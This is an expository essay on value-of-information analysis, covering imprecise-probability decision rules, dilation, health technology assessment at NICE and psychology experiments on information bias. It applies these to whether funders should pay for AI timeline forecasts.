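A maximin chooser picks the action whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this to playing against an opponent who picks the worst probability for her. The lowest expected value is 5.2 points for spending and 4.8 for saving, so she spends.

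Under minimax regret, she chooses the action with the smallest maximum loss compared with the best action. Spending loses at most 2.4 points, when the probability is 0.2, and saving loses at most 2.8, when it is 0.6, so she again spends. With two states and two actions, this rule gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range.

The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule allows any action that is best under at least one probability in the set, so the funder may either spend or save.

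The rules differ more when she has a hedge. Suppose the hedge yields 6 points whatever the timeline, instead of the 7 in the earlier example. Under both maximin and minimax regret she would choose it, because it guarantees 6 points and its largest regret is only 1.6. Levi's rule forbids it, because at every probability the better of spending and saving is worth at least 6.31. Maximality, a more permissive rule, excludes an action only if one other action beats it at every probability. It allows all three actions, since the hedge beats spending at a probability of 0.2 and saving at 0.6.

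Maximin and minimax regret also depend on where the range ends. If the funder lowered the top of her range from 0.6 to 0.5, she would save under both rules. Someone who adopts a range because she can't justify a single estimate of 0.4 therefore still has to justify the upper limit of 0.6.

Maximin also gives information a surprisingly high value. Without a forecast, the funder can guarantee an expected 5.2 points, and with a perfect one she can guarantee 9.2. Her maximin EVPI is therefore 4.0, which is more than perfect information is worth at any single probability. Iskandar proves that this can happen and warns analysts not to treat the maximin figure as the top of the range.

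The excess arises because information lets her avoid committing to one action, and a coin toss partly does the same. Spending on heads and saving on tails would guarantee her 6.2 points, so the coin would be worth one point to her even though it tells her nothing about timelines. The excess disappears if she can already mix her actions. If half the money does half the good, spending 7/13 of it now and saving the rest guarantees 6.31 points, and her maximin EVPI falls to 2.9.

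### When learning widens the range

New evidence usually narrows a range of probabilities, but sometimes the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. This effect is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 how common it can be.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) gives an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The probability m that the second toss matches the first could be anything from 0 to 1. Before either toss, the probability that the second lands heads is ½m + ½(1 − m), which is ½ whatever m is. If the first toss lands heads, this probability becomes m, and if it lands tails, it becomes 1 − m. Either way, seeing the first toss changes the probability from exactly ½ to a range from 0 to 1. If we knew that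 the tosses were independent, m would be ½ and the probability would stay at ½.

Bradley and Steele add a bet to a case like this. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble comes from. The bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, and before the draw someone offers to tell the bettor for free which urn the coin has picked. A maximin chooser would reason as follows:

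1. If she isn't told, the probability of black is ½. The bet is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, so she takes it.
2. If she learns that the urn is X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth somewhere between −1 and 3. The same is true of Y.
3. Its worst value is now −1, and refusing it is worth 0. She will therefore refuse it, whichever urn she hears about.
4. Learning the urn thus leads to 0 for certain, while staying ignorant is worth 1. She should pay any amount below 1 not to be told.

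A funder might face the same problem with a safety result that nobody knows how to interpret. Suppose she is choosing between technical research and governance work, and is sure that the probability of alignment being hard is 50 percent. Technical research is then worth 6 points and governance work 5.5. A laboratory is about to report whether its new system often remarks that it may be in a test. She thinks the two answers are equally likely but doesn't know which one would suggest that alignment is hard, so after either one her probability of "hard" would widen to a range of 20 to 80 percent. The lowest expected value in that range is 3.6 points for technical research and 5.2 for governance work. If she follows maximin, choosing the option with the better worst case, she would switch to governance work after either result. By her present probabilities, the free report would therefore lower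 her expected payoff by half a point.

Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, show how large the loss can be. Suppose someone knows that an event has a 99 percent chance of happening and must predict whether it will. She then observes something that might be related to the event in any way, and her range of probabilities for the event widens to between 0 and 1. To minimize her worst expected loss, she must now choose her prediction by tossing a fair coin. She will be right half the time, although she could have been right 99 percent of the time by ignoring what she saw.

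### Whether refusing evidence is rational

In their 2008 paper "Is Ignorance Bliss?", Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked when a person could reasonably pay not to learn something. Bradley and Steele credit them with a problem much like the urn problem. Kadane and his colleagues also discuss people who value ignorance for its own sake, such as the reader of a detective novel who doesn't want to hear who did it. Good's theorem doesn't cover that case, because knowing the murderer changes how much she enjoys the book. The urn case is more troubling because the bet stays the same and only the bettor's knowledge changes.

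Bradley and Steele think maximin is mainly at fault. They apply maximality instead, which lets the bettor either take or refuse the bet once she knows the urn. To compare learning with not learning, they take each probability in her set in turn. Under one of these, all the black marbles are in X, and learning would be worth 1.5 if she later bet only on X, 1 if she bet on both urns, 0 if she bet on neither, and −0.5 if she bet only on Y. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth slightly less than 1, which is between the highest and lowest of these values. So maximality permits her either to learn or to pay not to.

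They prove that, in general, maximality never requires anyone to avoid free evidence. This follows from Good's theorem, because for each probability in the set, the later choices that would make learning worthwhile are among those the person might make. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities always forbids paying to avoid evidence. A rule that ranks every pair of options, such as maximin, has to violate the principle that mixing two options with the same third one should not reverse a preference between them, and people who violate this principle can end up paying to avoid information. Maximality satisfies the principle but leaves some options unranked, so it often gives little guidance.

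The result also depends on whether the bettor can commit to a plan. If she could commit to taking the bet whichever urn she heard about, learning would be worth 1, the same as not learning. Bradley and Steele assume that she can't, and that she foresees her later choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* models the conflict as a game against an imagined opponent who sets the probabilities. Taking the bet either way is her best plan if he has to set them before she learns which urn it is, but she is right to refuse it if he can wait until she knows.

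Iskandar and Whitmeyer both calculate maximin VOI from plans made in advance. Free information then never has negative value, because one available plan is to ignore it. A foundation could therefore avoid the problem by writing down its response to each possible result before commissioning a study, as long as it keeps to the plan.

A third reply concerns how the range changes after new evidence. Bradley and Steele use the usual method, which updates every probability in the set by Bayes' rule, and they don't consider dilation a good reason to give it up. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares this method with others and finds that in one example Dempster's rule leaves the range unchanged whatever the result. An analyst who reports belief and plausibility has to state an updating rule before anyone can calculate what a further study would be worth.

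### Ambiguity aversion

Economists study a related preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, called ambiguity aversion. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn has ten red balls and twenty that are black or white in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white". No single probability of black fits both choices, because the first implies that it is below one third and the second implies that it is above one third.

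A person can have imprecise probabilities as her beliefs without being ambiguity averse, which means disliking not knowing the odds. The bettor who follows maximality has a range of probabilities but no settled dislike of ambiguity. The maximin chooser with the same range is averse to ambiguity, which makes her pay to avoid information.

Information can be worth more or less to an ambiguity-averse person than to someone who doesn't mind unknown odds. Counting the black balls in Ellsberg's urn would give her odds she can rely on. But learning which of Bradley and Steele's urns the marble comes from would take away a hedge, because while she doesn't know the urn, any shortage of black marbles in one is offset by the other.

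In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) tested for this effect in an experiment and found that some people do give truthful information a negative value. In the published version, they report that this can happen when the information makes hedging against ambiguity impossible, and that the value people place on information correlates with their ambiguity aversion. People who refuse a forecast may therefore be protecting a hedge, and their refusal wouldn't show that the forecast is useless to someone who follows a different rule.

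### What an analyst can still report

Iskandar recommends comparing the whole range of VOI with the cost of the research. For a funder whose probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the study that is right 80 percent of the time is worth between 0.48 and 1.85 points. If it costs as much as grants that would remove 0.4 points of risk, she should buy it whichever probability in her range is right. If it costs 2 points, she should not buy it. If it costs 1 point, the decision depends on the probability, and reporting only the VOI at 0.4, which is 1.76 points, would hide this.

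The analyst can also report the probabilities at which the study stops being worthwhile. If the study must add more than 1 point to be worthwhile, these are 0.27 and 0.54, from the threshold calculation. A reader then only has to decide whether her probability lies between them, which she may be able to do without choosing an exact number. An analyst who reports one figure for someone with a range of probabilities should name the decision rule used, because the same perfect forecast is worth 4.0 points under maximin and at most 3.08 at any single probability.

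Some forecasts are too expensive whatever probability the reader gives to short timelines. The funder's EVPI is highest at her threshold, so no timeline forecast can be worth more than 3.08 points to someone who maximizes expected value with her payoffs, even if that person has no idea how probable short timelines are. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for Cook's first spending model. Learning which timeline model is true helps most when the short one has a probability of 0.5625, where it adds at most 0.0197 to the funder's chance of success.

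## How health technology assessment uses these methods

Health technology assessment means judging whether a treatment does enough good to justify its cost to a health service. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses new medicines, and the National Health Service (NHS) has to fund the ones NICE recommends. Health economists have applied VOI to such decisions for more than 25 years, so their experience can help AI funders and regulators judge what the method needs to work.

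### Putting health and money in the same units

Assessors measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a state that people consider half as good counts as 0.5. The cost-effectiveness threshold λ is the most a health service will pay for one extra QALY. With it, an analyst can express a treatment's worth as a single number:

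net monetary benefit = λ × QALYs gained − extra cost

Suppose a drug adds half a QALY and costs £12,000 more than current care. If the health service values a QALY at £20,000, the drug's net monetary benefit is −£2,000, so the service should refuse it. At £25,000 per QALY, the net monetary benefit is £500, and the service should pay for the drug.

These are the lower ends of NICE's old and new ranges. NICE used £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until 31 March 2026, when it moved to £25,000 to £35,000 after a government decision. NICE already recommended 91 percent of the treatments it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expects the change to add three to five a year. The new range came with a trade deal, announced in *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (UK government, 2026), that exempts British medicines from US tariffs.

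In principle, the threshold should reflect the health that other patients lose when money goes to a new treatment. Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, argues that the new range is too high. She puts the cost of the deal at about £3 billion and cites research from York University that spending this money on prevention would produce 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as spending it on treatment. Treatment would therefore produce roughly 206,000 QALYs, at about £15,000 each. If that is right, other patients lose about two QALYs for each one gained from a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY. Manufacturers emphasise the patients who gain, and Marshall (2026) reports their estimate in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*.

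### From a model to a trial

*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* goes through most of the steps in a VOI analysis of SWiM, an online programme designed to help people keep weight off after a weight-loss course. SWiM costs £221 a person. In a small feasibility study, the estimated benefit after six months was 3.86 kg, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a benefit of 7.83 kg to a harm of 0.11 kg. Nobody knew how long any benefit would last.

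The analysts asked four experts for probability distributions of the programme's effect. On average, the experts expected a difference of about 2 kg after one year and 1.6 kg after two, much less than the feasibility study had found. The analysts then used a computer model that tracks the weight, blood sugar and illnesses of 50,000 simulated people over their lifetimes and adds up their QALYs and NHS costs. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation of 3,000 draws, which health economists call a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, and used the resulting values of net monetary benefit to estimate EVSI per patient.

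A research result helps every later patient who faces the same choice, so the analyst scales it up:

population VOI = VOI per patient × patients per year × years the result stays useful

For example, *Value of information analysis of an early intervention for subthreshold panic disorder* reports an EVPI of €652 per person at a threshold of €20,000 per QALY, or €129.7 million for a target population of 198,896. When the analysis included costs to society as well as to the health system, the treatment looked both cheaper and more effective, and the total EVPI fell to €29.5 million, less than a quarter of the first figure.

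An analyst can then use EVPPI to decide which quantities a study should measure. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* compares eight ways of treating elderly stroke patients and values a QALY at €50,000. EVPI is €8,959 per person. The largest EVPPI, €3,353, is for how disabled patients are soon after a stroke if they receive all three drugs. A new trial that recorded disability under all eight strategies would be worth €1,697 to €7,549 per person, depending on its size. A large trial is worth more than the largest EVPPI because it would improve the estimates for all eight strategies.

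The last step in the weight study was to compare each trial's value with its cost. The analysts considered 24 designs, each combining 500 or 2,000 participants, one or two years of follow-up, and one of six groups of people who had just finished a weight-loss course. The designs cost from £1,543,500 to £2,568,667, and the analysts assumed that the result would be useful for ten years. The table shows how much a trial would have to be worth per person to cover the cost of the cheapest design.

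| People who have just finished | Number per year | Value per person needed | Are the trials worth their cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five courses | 89,742 | £1.72 | Yes |
| Diabetes prevention | 53,000 | £2.91 | Yes |
| Behavioural weight management | 18,323 | £8.42 | Yes |
| Digital weight management | 14,000 | £11.03 | No |
| Specialist weight management | 5,446 | £28.34 | No |
| Diabetes remission | 960 | £160.78 | No |

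The trials were worthwhile only for the three largest groups, even though the experts assumed that the programme had the same effect on weight whichever course people had taken. The best design was the largest and longest trial, open to people from all the courses. This trial would pay for itself if it were worth £2.86 per person.

Waiting for a trial's results can cost more than running the trial. Homer, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, asked whether women should have an invasive bladder test before surgery. They valued a further trial at £30 million, then subtracted £1.8 million for running it and £8.9 million for the delay in acting on the better option, leaving a net gain of about £19 million. The best trial would enrol 404 women, allowing for the many who would not return their questionnaires.

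Those figures are open to doubt. In the pilot trial, women who had the test cost £138 less on average and, according to one health questionnaire, gained 0.008 more QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, the formula gives a net monetary benefit of £160 + £138 = £298. Homer and colleagues report only £160, which is the value of the QALYs without the savings. If they used that figure to value a further trial, the £30 million is probably too high, because a larger net benefit from the test would make a further trial less likely to change the choice. On a second questionnaire, a version of the one NICE prefers, women who had the test gained fewer QALYs. Using those results, not testing looked better, and the value of further research rose to £61 million.

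### Why statistical significance should not decide

In the bladder-test trial, neither the saving nor the difference in QALYs was statistically significant. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should still choose the treatment with the higher average net benefit, because it has to give the next patient one or the other. Many researchers would instead have doctors carry on as before until a larger trial settles the question. But insisting on significance first favours whichever treatment came earlier, and patients lose the expected difference in net benefit. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* adds that if two treatments are really equal, adopting the new one by mistake does no harm.

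Claxton argues that the remaining uncertainty matters to a separate decision about whether to do more research. Suppose a new treatment is better than the old one by an average of £500 of net benefit per patient, with normally distributed uncertainty about this difference and a standard deviation of £600. A trial with this result would have a p-value of about 0.4, which is far from significant, but the health service should still adopt the treatment. EVPI is £68 per patient, or £6.8 million for 10,000 patients a year over ten years, so a further trial costing £2 million might also be worth running.

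At a probability of 0.4, the funder likewise had good reason both to spend now and to pay for a study.

Public bodies do not always reason this way. In a seminar at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), Adrian Towse reviewed evidence that decision makers react negatively to uncertainty about a treatment's costs and benefits, and discussed possible justifications. One possible justification is that adopting a treatment can make later research harder.

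### Approval only in research

Claxton's two decisions are separate only if the research can still be done after a treatment is adopted and the health service can later stop using the treatment. Once a treatment is widely available, patients may refuse to join a trial in which they might not receive it. NICE can respond with an "only in research" recommendation, which restricts a treatment to people taking part in a study. OHE (2016) lists this as one of four types of recommendation, alongside "recommended", "optimised" and "not recommended". A health service can also approve a treatment for everyone and require research at the same time, which health economists call "approval with research".

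Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, set out what an assessor should ask before choosing between these options:

1. Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective, and how much health would the whole population gain or lose?
2. Is more evidence needed, and could researchers still collect it after approval?
3. Will some of the uncertainty resolve only with time, such as uncertainty about future prices?
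4. Would approval commit money that the health service could not recover?

A treatment can be cost-effective on current evidence and still not deserve immediate approval, as Claxton, Palmer and Longworth (2016) emphasise in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*.

In the example with 10,000 patients a year, suppose a trial would take three years and settle the question completely. The table gives the expected net benefit over ten years, before subtracting the trial's cost, for average advantages of £500 and £100 with the same standard deviation. It leaves out the few patients who would get the new treatment during the trial.

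| Decision | Average advantage of £500 | Average advantage of £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, with no further research | £50.0m | £10.0m |
| Approve only in research | £39.8m | £20.5m |
| Approve with research | £54.8m | £23.5m |

If approval would make the trial impossible, the NHS should approve the treatment with the £500 advantage at once, but restrict the one with the £100 advantage to research. If the trial could go ahead anyway, approval with research would be best for both. But if approval also requires equipment that the NHS could not resell, restricting the treatment with the £100 advantage to research is better once the equipment costs more than about £6.5 million.

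Medical devices are harder to assess than drugs. Rothery (2017) gives several reasons, including that users improve with practice, manufacturers keep changing the product, and prices shift over time. Any of these can make a trial's results outdated. A manufacturer also gains from research that supports its product, so Rothery considers how to divide the research's value between the manufacturer and the health service when deciding who should pay for it.

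### How far institutions use it

In 2020 a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, published two reports on good practice in VOI analysis. Neither covered how to report such an analysis, so researchers developed the CHEERS-VOI checklist, published in 2023. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards* describes how they started from 26 candidate items, and the final checklist has 28. In *Standardised reporting of economic evaluations*, Natalia Kunst, one of the checklist's developers, presents it as an addition to the general reporting standard for economic evaluations. The Dutch guidelines for economic evaluation have called for a VOI analysis since 2016.

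Some funders and agencies have used the methods. The University of York, where Claxton works, reports two externally funded pilot studies, work for NICE and the NHS research programme, and a commission to show how VOI could set research priorities in the United States. According to *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe*, VOI is arguably health economists' main methodological contribution to schemes in which a payer covers a device while researchers collect more data.

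These methods are still used unevenly, however. In 2011 the University of York called "only in research" an underused option, even though NICE was increasingly judging products soon after they were licensed, when there was little evidence. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a recent systematic review, found only three published analyses in its field. One concerned a leukaemia treatment for about six children a year in Ireland, with a population EVPI of €314,455. A trial could easily cost more than that, so Ireland would have little reason to pay for one alone. Countries facing the same decision could add their EVPIs together and share the cost.

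The analysis can also be hard to explain. *The use of early decision modelling and value of information analysis* describes a breast cancer trial whose analysts used VOI to decide which tumour tests to include. The trial's managers found the concepts unfamiliar, and the results depended heavily on assumptions that nobody could yet check. Even so, the managers considered the analysis informative, and it influenced the design while they still had several to choose from. This is a more modest role than deciding whether to run a trial at all.

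It is harder to establish how often a value-of-information analysis changes a funding decision than how many analysts have published one. This is partly because NICE decides whether the NHS should use a treatment, while a separate body pays for most public trials. An analyst may show NICE that a study is worth £30 million, but NICE cannot commission the study from its own budget.

### Which of these conditions AI governance could meet

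Health economists can calculate VOI because someone has already settled what to measure, how much it is worth and who decides. For AI, a foundation that cares mainly about catastrophe could use percentage points of risk, as the funder does. A government would also have to weigh growth, jobs and civil liberties. Surveys could help with that, since the QALY relies on asking the public how bad different states of health are. But surveys will not settle how much weight to give future generations, and Bostrom's break-even risk changed greatly depending on that weight.

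A researcher can observe whether a patient lives another year, but nobody can observe that a grant has lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Surveys cannot remove this difference, so assessors of AI would have to estimate the outcome from a model, with few chances to find out whether the model was right.

A threshold is easier to build, at least within one organisation. A foundation could use the amount of risk its least effective grant removes per dollar as a rough counterpart to NICE's threshold, since both represent the good that the money would have done elsewhere. It could revise this figure every year and apply it to both research and direct work. Different funders would probably set different thresholds, and NICE's experience suggests that even an official one can be disputed for decades.

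Some AI decisions recur often enough for population scaling. Funders choose grants every year, developers repeatedly decide whether to release a model, and many of them could use the same study. An analyst could add up the value of a published timeline forecast over all the funders who would act on it, as long as their payoffs are in the same units. It is harder to estimate how long the result will stay useful. If the weight trial's result lasted one year instead of ten, the best design would have to be worth £28.62 per person instead of £2.86. Within about two months, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so a test result for one model may apply to very few later decisions unless it is also informative about the next model.

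Researchers can randomly assign people to use an AI tutor or a customer-service system and measure what happens, but they cannot run a trial to measure the risk of human extinction. Expert judgment can fill part of the gap, as it did in the weight study, where four experts supplied the prior. But they had a feasibility study and trials of similar programmes to work from, and a later trial could show whether they were right. Forecasters could build a comparable record for AI by predicting test results and incidents over the next year, though success would be only weak evidence that they can predict a catastrophe.

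The most obvious gap is in authority, because in the cases from 2026 OpenAI itself decided which findings would delay a release, while NICE is independent of the companies whose drugs it assesses. A legislature could give a regulator similar power over AI models, including an equivalent of "only in research" that limits a new model to approved testers until certain results are in. The regulator should also be able to order the tests, or deciding and researching would be separate, as they are for NICE. Someone would also need to set the level of risk the regulator may accept. In England, ministers have now decided what a QALY is worth and NICE applies their figure, but no government has set a figure for how much risk of catastrophe a developer may impose on everyone else.

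## Why people want forecasts that cannot change their decisions

A funder or regulator could have an agreed measure of outcomes, a threshold and the authority to act, and still pay for useless forecasts. People often want information that could not change their decision, a tendency psychologists call information bias. In some experiments, getting this information also changed people's choices, although it gave them no good reason to choose differently.

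### Tests that cannot change the treatment

In *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) asked people whether a doctor should order a scan for a patient with one of three made-up diseases. The patient has an 80 percent chance of having globoma, and otherwise has either popitis or flapemia. Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. The scan is always positive for popitis, always negative for flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative for globoma.

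Out of 100 such patients, 80 have globoma, and 40 of those will test positive. At most 20 patients have popitis, so after a positive result globoma is still at least twice as likely as popitis. After a negative result, globoma is likewise at least twice as likely as flapemia. The doctor should therefore treat the patient for globoma whatever the scan result. According to *Information Bias*, an online summary of the experiment, many people still said they would need more tests. The scan may have appealed to them because it rules out one of the two rarer diseases.

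### Paying to postpone a choice

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would end the day before they got their results, but for $5 they could keep it open until after the results came out. Other students read a version in which they already knew whether they had passed.

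| What the students knew | Bought the holiday | Declined it | Paid $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| They had failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Nothing yet | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew their result bought the holiday, whether they had passed or failed, but most of those who didn't know paid to wait. Tversky and Shafir argue that the holiday is a reward after a pass and a consolation after a fail, so a student who doesn't know her result has no definite reason to go.

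These percentages alone don't prove that students paid for useless information. About 30 percent paid the $5 even when they knew their result, perhaps to have more time to think. In another group that answered both versions, a third would have bought the holiday after one result but not the other, so the result was useful to them. If the students who would pay anyway and those whose choice depended on the result were different people, together they could account for nearly all of the 61 percent.

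Ziano et al. (2021) repeated the study with 890 people, and FORRT's replication database entry, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, records the outcome as mixed. The holiday effect was at least as strong as before (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.30 compared with 0.22). The original study's other problem was a gamble. Most students would bet again if they knew they had won the first bet, and most would if they knew they had lost it, but only 36 percent would if they didn't know the result. This effect was much weaker in the replication, and its confidence interval included zero.

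Tversky and Shafir also found that people choose consistently once they are aware of what they would do after each outcome. So before paying for a forecast, a funder could ask herself what she would do after each possible result.

### Waiting for news and then acting on it

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, found that waiting for a fact can change what people choose, even if waiting is little trouble. They told one group a fact from the start and let another group wait to learn it. The last column includes people in the second group who decided without waiting.

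| Decision and fact | Said yes if they knew from the start | Said yes if they could wait to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Take a course that a less popular professor will teach | 82% | 71% |
| Admit a college applicant with a B average | 57% | 46% |
| Approve a mortgage for someone with an unpaid $5,000 debt | 29% | 56% |
| Buy a half-price CD player despite a $90 repair bill | 91% | 55% |
| Enter a raffle whose winner must pay $30 for a tape player | 57% | 23% |
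| Accept $2 when another player keeps $8 | 80% | 65% |

In the mortgage case, people in the second group knew only that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000. Three quarters of them waited, and 72 percent of those who waited approved the loan after learning that the debt was $5,000. When the alternative was $1,000, so that $5,000 was bad news, only 29 percent of those who waited approved it. When people heard no amounts in advance, waiting made no significant difference.

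Bastardi and Shafir conclude that people who have waited for a fact pay more attention to it and assume it should determine their choice. In another version of the CD player problem, people read in the option to wait that the shops were already closed. Just as many people waited, but most of them then bought the player.

The last two decisions in the table involved real money. The raffle is weak evidence because only about seven students waited, but 133 people took part in the $10 game, where rejecting the offer left both players with nothing. Shafir later asked dialysis nurses a hypothetical question about donating a kidney to a relative. Princeton University reports that 65 percent of those who first chose to have a compatibility test said they would donate, compared with 44 percent of those who knew from the start that they were suitable. We can't say which answer was better for the nurses.

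Accurate information can therefore do harm even if it is free and no rival reacts to it. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people use the information to choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

### Paying for confidence

Students imagining a holiday might have reasons to wait that the researchers didn't think of. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, removed most of these reasons by hiding $20 in one of two boxes, A or B. A computer chose one of two urns with equal probability, then drew a ball from it to decide which box held the money. In one version, all the balls in the first urn and 60 percent of those in the second were marked A. Box A was therefore the better choice either way, but students could pay 50 cents to learn which urn the computer had used.

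| When students could pay | Share who paid |
|---|---|
| Before choosing a box | 78% |
| After saying which box they would choose for each urn, but before choosing | 52% |
| After choosing a box | 5% |

Asking students to think through each case first didn't reliably deter them from paying. It made a statistically significant difference in only one of the 14 combinations of odds and fees that the researchers compared. But hardly anyone paid after choosing a box, so the students didn't simply want to know which urn the computer had used. One wrote, "I paid the fee to give me confidence in my decision." In a version with three urns, most of those who paid asked whether the computer had used the one with the worst odds.

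The three groups in the table had only 21 to 23 students each, but others still wanted useless information when they faced the same choice repeatedly. A funder who feels she needs one more forecast before committing may want the same kind of confidence. If so, she could decide first and then ask herself whether she still wants to pay for the forecast.

### When the motive is reasonable

Wanting information for its own sake can be reasonable. *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information* describes curiosity as a desire to fill gaps in what one knows, and argues that people seek answers to questions they like thinking about and avoid questions they don't. Someone who is interested in the future of AI, or who sleeps better after reading a timeline forecast, benefits from the forecast even if it doesn't change her decisions. But a foundation's director should not spend grant money on forecasts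 for her own peace of mind.

Information that is useless for one decision may be useful for another. In Bastardi and Shafir's example, a man who will go fishing whatever the weather can still use a rain forecast to decide whether to take a coat. Similarly, a timeline forecast might not change a foundation's total spending but might affect how long a lease it signs. It may also help with choices nobody has thought of yet, though people could say this of almost any study.

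Buying a forecast in the mistaken belief that it will help with a particular decision is an error, but changing the decision because of a result that should have made no difference is a worse one.

### Whether timeline updates matter

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that most updates to AI timelines make no difference to someone with a robust intervention. She campaigns for an indefinite pause on developing the most capable AI systems until it is safe to continue. She thinks that for at least two years the risk has been high enough and near enough to justify this, so small changes in the expected date don't affect what she does. If such changes often alter someone's plans, she suspects the plans are too fragile. She accepts that a good estimate can help with planning and public outreach, but thinks people are drawn to timelines because they want to be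 right and because forecasting feels like a game.

The funder's calculations partly support Elmore. Cook found that changes of less than 10 percentage points in a funder's probability were worth almost nothing, and the hedge that yielded 7 points under either timeline made a weak study worthless. But an action that works well under every timeline isn't necessarily the best choice under each one. With the hedge available, perfect information was still worth 2.4 points to the funder, because she would have dropped the hedge had she known the timeline. Elmore's argument is therefore strong against small updates and much weaker against large ones. Even a campaigner for a pause might have to choose between a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate and a weaker law that could pass next year.

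Elmore also describes people who give up projects that might have had their greatest effect in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turn out to be worse. She thinks they treat the median date as a deadline. But as Ord's book example showed, a project that might finish too late can still be worth more than a quicker one.

Someone who replied to Elmore agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought that narrowing the range of likely dates would be very useful. This is most plausible for decisions about careers and budgets, where some options take longer than others to produce results. A student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job that starts next month has more use for a timeline forecast than Elmore does.

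The same person argued that well-supported forecasts had already drawn governments' attention, and that many people whose actions may matter most still don't expect powerful AI soon. Elmore answered that timelines cause panic and invite people to quibble over dates. The value of a forecast meant to persuade depends on what its readers do differently. Readers have less reason to believe it if they suspect the forecaster would have published only an alarming result.

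A forecast might also help organisations coordinate. If one foundation trains researchers and another plans to hire them, both benefit from preparing for the same dates, even if neither is sure of them. Working on a forecast can suggest a new option too, but none of the VOI formulas can measure this benefit because they start from a fixed list of actions. These are good reasons to pay for some forecasts, but they don't show that a monthly update is worth more than an annual one.

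Little evidence exists about what people did after reading AI forecasts. Elmore's account of abandoned projects and her critic's account of interest from governments are both personal impressions, without counts or a comparison group. At OpenAI in 2026, the findings that clearly changed decisions came from incidents and from tests of particular models. A foundation could collect better evidence with little effort by recording its planned grants before each major forecast, then checking afterwards which plans it changed and why.

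### A test before commissioning a forecast

The experiments suggest four steps to take before paying for a forecast:

1. Write down what you would do today without it.
2. List the results it might bring and what you would do after each.
3. Estimate how likely each result is and how much you would gain if it changed your action.
4. Multiply each gain by its probability, add them up, and compare the total with what the forecast's price would achieve if you spent it on the work itself.

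Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on either doctoral scholarships or one-year fellowships in AI safety. It measures success in years of useful research completed before advanced AI arrives. In this made-up example, if AI arrives within five years, the scholarships yield 20 research-years and the fellowships 100. If it arrives later, the scholarships yield 300 and the fellowships 150. The director gives early arrival a 40 percent chance, so the expected yield is 188 research-years for the scholarships and 130 for the fellowships. Without a forecast she would fund the scholarships, and she would switch to the fellowships only if the probability of early arrival rose above about 65 percent.

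A forecasting group offers her a new study for $300,000. She writes down three results that she thinks it might bring:

| Her probability of early arrival after the study | Chance of this result | Scholarships | Fellowships | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 244 | 140 | None |
| 45% | 40% | 174 | 127.5 | None |
| 70% | 20% | 104 | 115 | 11 |

She can check her table by averaging the first column, weighted by the second. The average must equal her current estimate of 40 percent. If it doesn't, she already expects the study to shift her estimate in one direction, and she should change it now.

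Only the last result would change her decision, so the study is worth 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 research-years. The $300,000 would buy about 5.6 research-years if she spent it on scholarships, so she should turn the study down. It would be worth buying if the price fell below about $117,000, or if two other foundations with the same choice and beliefs shared the cost with her.

The table can also help her avoid misusing the study if she buys it. Suppose she waits months for the results and they raise her probability from 40 to 45 percent. She might treat this as a reason to switch to fellowships, just as the people who waited for news about a debt based their decision on it. Switching would lose her 46.5 research-years. If she would make this mistake whenever she got that result, her expected loss would be 18.6 research-years, more than eight times what she could gain from the study. Because she has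 already written down the 65 percent threshold, she can see that 45 percent is too low to justify switching.
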